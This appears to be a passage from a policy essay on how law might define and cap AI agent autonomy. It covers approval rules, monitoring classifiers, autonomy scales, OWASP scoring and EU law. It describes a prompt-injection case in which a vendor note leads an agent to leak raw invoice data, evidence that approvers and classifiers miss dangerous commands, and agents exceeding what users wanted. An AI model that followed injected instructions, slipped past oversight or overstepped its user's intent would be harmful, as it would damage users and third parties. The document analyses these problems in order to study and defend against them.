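Whether an action is reversible depends partly on what happens after it. Version-control software keeps earlier versions, so a developer can reverse a merge in minutes. But many companies release merged code automatically, and if the new code deletes customer records, restoring the old code won't bring the records back. Almost all emails are irreversible, even routine ones that have little impact, such as a note confirming a meeting.

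**Money** is the easiest criterion to check. It needs a threshold on total spending, because an agent with a limit of €1,000 per payment could pay a €9,000 invoice in ten parts. A spending threshold also wouldn't catch the mailbox theft, which involves no payment.

The **legal effect** of a message depends on its content. "We accept your offer" may form a contract, while a thank-you note sent to the same person through the same function does not. Somebody has to read the message to classify it, and reading it is most of the work of approving it.

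Requiring approval for actions with **effects on third parties** would cover the gym agent, which cancelled a stranger's booking without spending money. Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses a similar criterion. He lets software review his agent's coding actions but checks work that affects other teams himself. The criterion misses harm to the user, such as deleting the only copy of their photographs.

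Combining the criteria doesn't solve the problem. If any action that met one of them needed approval, a mail assistant would have to ask before every reply. If only actions that met all four needed approval, paying an invoice might qualify, but deleting a hospital's records would not, because it spends no money.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a risk assessment that classifies actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is sensible for one organisation, but two companies could follow the advice and still assess the same action differently. Some of the agencies' examples are also very broad. Outgoing network traffic, for example, read literally, includes every web page a research agent opens.

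A more precise approach is to judge each action by its circumstances. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four groups of actions to block: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting others. The agent can edit files inside the project without this check because developers can review those edits later through version control. But because the classifier has to interpret each case, a company cannot tell from the rules exactly which actions it will block, which would also make the rules harder for a court to apply than a payment limit.

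### How often people catch a dangerous request

Doubts about human oversight predate language-model agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people were largely unable to provide the oversight the policies expected. He argued that such policies also made faulty tools seem legitimate and let agencies shift the blame to the person overseeing the tool. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt a tool. Green was writing about algorithms that advise officials, such as risk scores, but there is now a lot of data on the same question from the use of coding agents.

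According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. These numbers don't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because if only 2% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. Anthropic points out that users do reject some things, including 39% of the plans Claude presents. But users may reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently, which is rarely a reason to reject a single command.

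Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

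The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so owners of real systems would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But even if real users did several times better than 13.6%, they could still miss most dangerous commands.

Many users have stopped reviewing actions in advance. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. This seems to become more common with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Resilient Cyber's *The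 human in the loop illusion* reports that interruptions also rose, from 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users have partly switched from approving actions to watching the agent and stopping it. That can work when an agent goes off course slowly, but a payment that takes one second is finished before the user can step in.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompting, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do to the files; a few reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

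Software also tends to treat past approval as permission for future actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against inferring permission from repeated approval, which may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. Otherwise, if a user stops an agent from deleting a folder with one command, the agent might try another.

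### What the approver sees

Even an attentive approver can fail if the approval request leaves out the important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

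The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
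| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last interface showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the original instruction. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. Volunteers did equally badly with both when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

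Half of the requests were unsafe, a far higher share than an ordinary user would see. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, those shown the short description would approve five or six of the ten unsafe requests, refuse about 80 legitimate ones and spend four and a half hours on the task. With the best interface, they would approve two or three unsafe requests, refuse about 140 legitimate ones and spend over nine hours. People would probably also become less alert, since almost every request would be harmless.

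A rule that requires "approval" without specifying what the approver sees omits a detail that can halve the number of failures. But a company that applied a stricter rule to every small action would need staff to spend nearly all their time on approvals.

### Fewer approvals

The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

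The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports this, but another study is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

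One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group blocked 53.9% while answering only ten prompts, which a model selected and which included all seven overreaching actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group blocked only about 40%.

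The third group did worst mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Reducing prompts from 18 to ten or eleven did not make people stricter. Some of the overreach was harmless, though. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would want a real assistant to make. Fewer prompts may help a programmer who sees hundreds a day, but Yan's results give no reason to expect much benefit for somebody who sees 20.

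### Reversible actions

Developers can also make actions easier to undo. A mail service can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, a storage system can keep deleted files for a month, and an agent can schedule a payment for the next day. The user then has a limited time to cancel or reverse an action and doesn't have to approve every action in advance.

Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions people can review only afterwards should be more easily reversible than those that need approval. Their proposed action ledger lets users review the agent's actions without slowing it down. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations be able to audit and reverse an agent's actions, and Salerno and colleagues want prompts to make clear whether an action is reversible.

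Delaying an action so that it can be cancelled works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. A ten-minute delay is acceptable for a newsletter but could make an urgent warning useless. Software also can't undo some harms, such as a stranger having seen a password.

### Automated review

Anthropic's main answer is to replace most approval prompts with a classifier that decides which actions to block. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own employees, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of these misses, it recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

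In the later experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while the testers caught only six that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone, so human approval added almost nothing in that setting. People might contribute more if they reviewed only the few cases where the classifier was uncertain. Claude Code does something similar by falling back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

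OWASP's wording raises the question of whether such a check is independent. Shavit and colleagues warn that an injected instruction that hijacks an agent may also hijack the system monitoring it. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the web pages and files that could contain hostile text. It also removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approving a bad action. The classifier and the agent are still both Anthropic models, so they may miss the same problems.

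OWASP's definition of the fault mentions independent verification, which software could provide, but its remedy requires human approval. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, criticizes commercial agents because they tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant prompts, and users cannot always control that review.

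### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring (listed in Annex III) and systems built into certain regulated products such as machinery (Annex I). A mail assistant is not high-risk merely because it can send a damaging email.

The duty does not apply yet. It will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. An amending regulation postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Official Journal of the European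 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Unlike OWASP's test, Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before it happens. An agent could therefore comply while taking high-impact actions without asking for approval, provided its overseers can follow what it does and intervene effectively. Asking before each action would not guarantee compliance, because the overseers might not understand the requests.

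The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A training session might achieve that without helping them catch more mistakes. The requirement that oversight be effective is potentially much stronger, but the Article sets no measure of effectiveness.

Article 14 comes closest to an approval rule in its requirements for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight* emphasises that they must confirm it separately, so one person cannot just countersign the other's decision. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

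Adding a second reviewer helps only modestly if both reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous requests. Two reviewers with that miss rate would together miss about 75%, even if their mistakes were independent. Two tired reviewers looking at the same uninformative screen would probably make many of the same mistakes.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

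This gives "high-impact" a narrow legal meaning. An agent that rejects a job applicant by email probably makes such a decision. An agent that merges code or pays a company's invoice usually doesn't, even if a mistake costs millions, because it isn't deciding anything about an individual.

The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole, since a company could have an employee click "approve" on every automated decision. European data protection authorities addressed this by stating in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

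The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related problem in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and gives the score to banks. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

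The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the person would have no effective protection, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it since it would not count as having made a decision.

The ruling is relevant to agents because the court considered more than who formally made the decision. If an agent ranks loan applications and an employee approves its recommendations, the formal approval alone would not settle which of them had really made the decision. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while the agent and the employee may belong to the same one. The court also did not quantify how heavily a decision-maker must rely on an automated result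 for the ruling to apply.

An approval rate would be a poor way to supply that figure, because a 97% rate could mean that the employee clicks without reading or that the agent is right 97% of the time. A better method, which Anthropic used on its testers, is to plant requests that a careful person would refuse and count how many the reviewers reject. A regulator could set a minimum for that number, although staff who know about the test may be more careful while it lasts.

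Such a minimum would suit the security purpose of approval, which is to stop damaging actions. It would also allow automated review wherever that works better, whereas a law that required a person to click "approve" might mandate the less effective check. Article 22 has a different purpose, which is to entitle a rejected applicant to ask for a person who can listen and change the outcome. A more accurate classifier doesn't meet that request. A legislator who writes "human approval" into an autonomy criterion has to decide which purpose the approval serves, because an agent could satisfy one without satisfying the other.

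## Scales that grade how agentic a system is

OWASP's first two categories compare a system's agency with what it needs, and the third depends on whether anyone checks high-impact actions. None of them measures how much agency a system has. A mail summariser with a forgotten send function has excessive agency, while an agent that runs a business unattended for a week may not. A law that capped autonomy would have to specify an amount, and AI developers and researchers have proposed several scales for measuring it. The scales measure different things, so an agent can rank near the bottom of one and near the top of another.

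### OpenAI's four dimensions

In their 2023 OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues define a system's agenticness as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". They divide it into four dimensions and illustrate each with a pair of systems.

| Dimension | What it covers | Less agentic example | More agentic example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
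| Goal complexity | How hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve | A classifier that sorts questions into law and programming | A system that answers those questions correctly |
| Environmental complexity | How many domains, parties and tools are involved, and for how long | A program that plays only chess | A program that plays any board game expertly |
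| Adaptability | How well the system handles the unexpected | Rule-based customer service | A human representative |
| Independent execution | How reliably it achieves its goals with little human help | A traditional car | A car that drives itself in certain circumstances |

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" states that "no clear line" separates agents from systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Agenticness is therefore a matter of degree. Developers can raise it by adding tools such as web browsing, which makes a model more adaptable. The term does not imply consciousness or human-like behavior, and many purely digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

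The paper gives no units for the four dimensions and no rule for combining them. Its definition of agenticness also includes reliability, so a developer could get under a legal cap on agenticness by making an agent less reliable. Suppose two unsupervised agents have the same access to a company's accounts, and one pays the right invoices while the other often pays the wrong ones. The second is less agentic under the paper's definition.

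Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says the field still has no standard definition of an agent. It also uses the word "agenticness" but gives it five dimensions, including learning and consistency over time. It quotes OpenAI's current description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which keeps independence but drops complexity and adaptability. It also quotes Anthropic's definition, which requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. A model that calls the same mail tool at the same point in a fixed script is arguably an agent under this definition but not under Anthropic's other one.

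### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They name each level after the user's role and do not take the difficulty of the task into account. Their example is an agent that a user asks to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

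| Level | User's role | Division of work | User's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request | Full control |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan, and they work in parallel | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes |
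| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential | Can approve or reject |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level. This supports their main claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability.

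They also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that has only a calculator but calculates all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. OWASP's "excessive agency" mixes the two. Excessive functionality and excessive permissions concern agency in this narrower sense, and only excessive autonomy concerns autonomy.

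Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to a government agency, non-profit or company, along with evidence that it stays at or below a particular level. This outside body would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or environment invalidated it. This would help with connectors that gain functions through automatic updates, though it could require many renewals.

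They suggest finding the level by measuring how much help an agent needs:

1. Testers choose a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it passes, it is L5.
2. If it fails, a user gives the kind of help that belongs to L4, such as approvals.
3. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes, and the help it needed then determines its level.

This procedure has the same problem as OpenAI's definition. Suppose a mail assistant never consults anyone and gets 70% of its replies right. If the pass mark is 90%, it fails the first round and might pass only once a user corrects its plans, which would make it L3. In use, it would still send its wrong replies without asking. On easier tasks, it would pass alone and be rated L5. A certificate that states a maximum level should therefore be based on tasks the agent can manage, or on whether it stops to ask,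 regardless of its success rate.

### Settings in the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, grade agents without running them, which is cheaper and avoids accidents during the test. They read the source code of applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- **Actions:** whether the agent can only converse, use particular tools or run any code.
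- **Environment:** how far the software confines the agent.
- **Orchestration:** whether the developer fixes the sequence of steps, limits it or leaves it open.
- **Human involvement:** whether the agent always, sometimes or never consults a person.
- **Observability:** whether people get explanations, only logs or nothing.

Some of these ratings come directly from a setting. AutoGen, for instance, has a setting called "human_input_mode", and an application that sets it to "never" gets the higher rating for human involvement. Three researchers rated ten applications this way. Eight got the higher rating for actions and seven for human involvement.

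A setting can be misleading, however. An application may consult its user through one agent while several others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks before every mouse click. If a developer writes "ask before sending anything unusual" only in the prompt, the setting can still be "never". That rating would be partly fair, because a prompt is a weak way to enforce a limit.

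### What an agent can do, may do and does

ExxonMobil uses two scales for its own agents. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade what an agent can technically do from C1 to C5 and what the company allows it to do from A1 to A5. They compare this to employment, where a person may be fully able to do a task and still need approval for it.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
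| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns results when called | Does single tasks when a person invokes it |
| 2 | Helps people decide | Recommends, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or other mitigation |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step, even where actions are irreversible |
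| 5 | Runs whole operations and adapts | Makes decisions itself within policies that people set |

Reviewers first assess the capability level, which sets the highest allowed level. They then consider whether the risk is acceptable and lower the allowed level until it is. If the risk is still too high at A1, the application needs a redesign.

The company has deployed two agents one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is down a well.

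This separation would help a regulator. A cap on capability would ban the data agent however closely people supervised it, while a cap on allowed autonomy would let the company keep it at A3. But the allowed level depends on the company's own risk questionnaire and on how much accountability it will accept, so two companies could run identical agents at different levels and both follow the framework.

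Feng and colleagues object to a similar confusion in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which set some of their risk thresholds by whether a model can complete certain tasks autonomously. An agent that earns money on its own would cross such a threshold, but one that needs a user to click "approve" once would not, even though the two are about equally risky.

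Anthropic studied what agents actually do by having Claude rate 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface from 1 to 10 for autonomy and, separately, for risk. Agents that watched a mailbox and alerted staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while those that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. Claude rated each call in isolation, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later, so some of the autonomy ratings are probably too high.

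Anthropic also measured how long its coding agent works before it stops. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Duration would be a bad legal measure, though, because a faster model would finish the same work sooner and seem less autonomous.

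### One mail assistant on every scale

A hypothetical assistant answers routine mail by itself and asks its owner before sending anything else. It can list, read, search and send mail. It runs in a confined environment, keeps logs and has no memory between sessions.

Three more scales grade a system quite differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out six levels, based on which rights a system exercises without a human at the moment of action. The right to use tools is at level 3, the right to act at level 4 and the right to delegate at level 5. A scale by Mirsky, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies to agents that send email and run shell commands, depends partly on whether an agent recognises its own limits. The third scale, which Cihon and colleagues include in an overview, measures task length and is based on work by the evaluation group METR.

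| Scale | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agenticness | No overall grade | Simple goals, but anybody can write to the mailbox, and routine replies need no help |
| User roles | L4 of 5 | The owner only approves exceptions |
| Code inspection | Middle on most attributes | Particular tools, confined environment, logs |
| ExxonMobil, capability | C3 of 5 | It completes a defined task with tools |
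| ExxonMobil, allowed autonomy | A3 or A4 of 5 | A3 only if the owner can recall a sent message or some other mitigation exists |
| Rights without a human | 4 of 6 | It sends mail but does not delegate |
| Mirsky | L2 or L3, from L0 to L5 | L3 only if it reliably recognises which messages to hand over |
| Task length | 1, from 0 to 5 | A person needs a few minutes for a routine reply |
| Anthropic's ratings | About 7.5 of 10 for autonomy, under 2 for risk | Similar to agents that watch mail or send meeting reminders |

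The low grade for task length and the high grade for the user's role are both reasonable, because the work is easy and nobody supervises most of it.

The disagreement with Mirsky's scale is more awkward for a legislator. An agent that asks for help more often is less autonomous on the scale of user roles, but on Mirsky's an agent reaches L3 by recognising when a task is beyond it and handing control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* places its agents at L2 because they could not do this reliably, although they could run shell commands. A law that allowed agents up to L2 would therefore permit those agents but ban the mail assistant if it was good at passing difficult messages to its owner.

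Under ExxonMobil's scales, an agent at C3 may have at most A3, which requires approval, a way to reverse each action or some other mitigation. Sending an email is irreversible, so the assistant could not send routine replies on its own unless the developer added a safeguard, such as holding each message for ten minutes.

The assistant's grade is still unclear if its owner has to press "send" on every message. The owner's role is then clearly to approve, which suggests L4, but Feng and colleagues also describe L1 agents as carrying out their suggestions only after approval. Under ExxonMobil's framework, the assistant is at A2 if the owner sends the message and at A3 if the agent sends it after the owner's click. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids this problem with a separate level for agents that take consequential actions only after approval.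 The next level up is for agents that act alone within set bounds, so the original assistant would be on one level for routine replies and on another for everything else.

### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP has a numerical scale too, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which reached version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). It scores individual vulnerabilities in an agent, so an agent with no known vulnerability has no score.

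An assessor starts with the vulnerability's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. The assessor then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors: acting without human sign-off, powerful tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents and self-modification. OWASP combines them as follows, where B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten factors:

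Uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither does. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation, and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, including 0 for tools and 0.5 for autonomy, and T is 0.97:

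Uplift = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 = 7.1

That is a High rating for an assistant with no relevant tools. OWASP rates all ten of its worked examples High or Critical, though all ten assume weak or no mitigation.

The assistant's High rating depends on a doubtful half-point for self-modification. OWASP scores it 1 because it updates its own goal, but under OWASP's rubric a 1 is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or generate or run code. Agents that can change only their own prompts or configuration get 0.5. With that score, the assistant's overall rating would be 6.7, which is Medium.

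Adding the factors also treats them as interchangeable. A chatbot with full marks for language, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory has the same sum, 5, as an agent with full marks for autonomy, tools, language, context and unpredictability. Both get the same uplift for the same flaw, although only the agent can delete a database. Some permissions are dangerous only in combination, so removing one may prevent an attack completely, but it lowers the sum by at most one point.

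Human approval alone makes little difference to the score. If the mailbox theft has a CVSS score of 6.0 and the mail assistant's factors add up to 4.0, including 0.5 for autonomy, the score is 7.6 with T at 0.97 and no mitigation. It falls to 7.4 if the owner approves every message and rises to 7.7 if the assistant never asks for approval. All three scores are in the same band, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. However, if the assessor also counts the approval step as a partial mitigation, the score drops from 7.4 to 6.1, which is Medium.

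Strong mitigation has the opposite problem. It lowers the whole score by a third, so even the worst possible vulnerability can score no more than 6.7. A law that applied to agents with a High rating would therefore exempt any developer who convinced an assessor that its mitigation was strong.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores only show an order and that the gaps between them aren't necessarily equal, so they shouldn't be averaged. The same caution applies to the ten ratings that go into the formula, because nothing establishes that going from no memory to session memory adds as much danger as going from supervised actions to partly unsupervised ones. The scores can still help a security team decide what to fix first, as OWASP intended.

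### The driving-automation precedent

The best-known scale of this kind is the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale of driving automation, which has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car helps with a task such as steering, and at level 2 it helps with steering and acceleration together. At level 3 it drives itself, but a person must take over if necessary. At level 4 the car handles those situations itself, and at level 5 it can do so in any environment.

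*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites these levels as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field. It bases its own risk tiers for agents on the user roles of Feng and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues also cite a classification by Soder and colleagues (2025) that draws lessons about liability for AI agents from the Automated Vehicles Act.

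The SAE levels suit legal use partly because they specify who had to respond when something went wrong, which a court would ask anyway. They also combine several dimensions into one number. Cihon and colleagues identify these as the limits on the environment, the responsibility for the driving task and the fallback. A single number works because the dimensions all describe driving, which everyone recognises, and because a manufacturer can specify the roads and weather it built the car for.

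Agents differ on each of these points. The mail assistant's environment changes whenever somebody connects a new tool, and its activity changes with every request. A human fallback is less useful when an agent can complete a payment before anyone reacts. Shavit and colleagues also use a level 3 car as an example, but only for independent execution, one of their four dimensions.

Zheng and colleagues criticise the analogy on different grounds, arguing that scales modelled on SAE's often merge capability and permission into one progression. This causes problems when the same agent may act freely in one department but only give advice in another. A law could adopt SAE's idea of naming who must respond to a failure without combining capability and permission in a single scale.

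### What a legal threshold would need

A legal threshold needs inputs that an inspector can observe, such as tool lists, account rights, approval settings and logs. Goal complexity doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on how hard a person would find the task and how many other tasks the system could do. The approach in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* looks more promising, since records can often show which rights a system used without a human involved at the moment of action. Lawmakers would still have to choose whether to base the threshold on what the agent could do, what its deployer allowed or what it did. Logs only record what the agent did, and an agent that has never made an unapproved payment may still be able to make one.

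Different inspectors also need to reach the same grade. Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.64 overall, which they call substantial.

| Attribute | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

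If the three ratings were equally common, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that two raters agreed about 76% of the time. For actions, where kappa was 0.30, they would have agreed about 53% of the time. This low agreement is worrying because most security rules are based on what an agent can do. Developers had added custom tools and other frameworks, which made the code harder to assess. The low kappa may exaggerate the problem, though, because kappa tends to be low when most cases belong in one category, and eight of the ten applications got the higher rating for actions. With ratings that uneven, raters could agree more than three-quarters of the time and still have a kappa of 0.30.

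Ten applications are too few to settle the matter, and the raters were researchers with no stake in the result. A developer's own assessor would have a reason to choose the lower grade in doubtful cases. Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions, but they leave studying how reviewers' judgments vary to future work.

Some cases will fall between two levels, however carefully people define the levels. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted developers' written answers about AI autonomy into levels with a fixed series of yes-or-no tests. When an answer fitted two adjacent levels, the researchers recorded it as lying between them and kept that uncertainty in their statistics. A court that has to decide whether an agent is lawful cannot leave the grade uncertain, so the law would have to specify which way to decide doubtful cases, or who has to prove the grade.

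The rule for combining dimensions matters just as much. Suppose two agents from Feng and colleagues, the calculator that runs unsupervised all day and the agent with many tools that keeps asking its user, are each high on one dimension and low on the other. Adding the ratings gives each agent a middling total, the same as an agent rated moderate on both dimensions. If the law applies when either rating is high, it covers both agents, including the harmless calculator. If it requires both ratings to be high, it covers neither, and applies only to agents that have powerful tools and use them without asking.

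Requiring both seems to fit the purpose of a cap on autonomy best. But it would let a developer avoid the cap by adding an approval prompt to an agent with powerful tools, even if users approved nearly everything without reading it.

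## How law decides what is necessary for a purpose

Unlike the scales of autonomy, OWASP's first two categories measure an agent against what its job requires. Privacy law has used similar tests for over twenty years, and courts have worked out in some detail what a company must show. These tests would rule out a send function that developers forgot to remove from a mail summariser, but they set almost no limit on an agent whose stated purpose is to help with anything.

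### Necessary data under the GDPR

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The article's data minimisation principle requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

Article 25 makes this a rule for system design. By default, a system may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2024), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, quotes the Article as covering the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and accessibility. Accessibility comes closest to what engineers call a permission. If a company's mail assistant can open every employee's mailbox, all that mail is accessible to it even if it only ever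 reads one person's, so there is arguably a breach before any damage happens.

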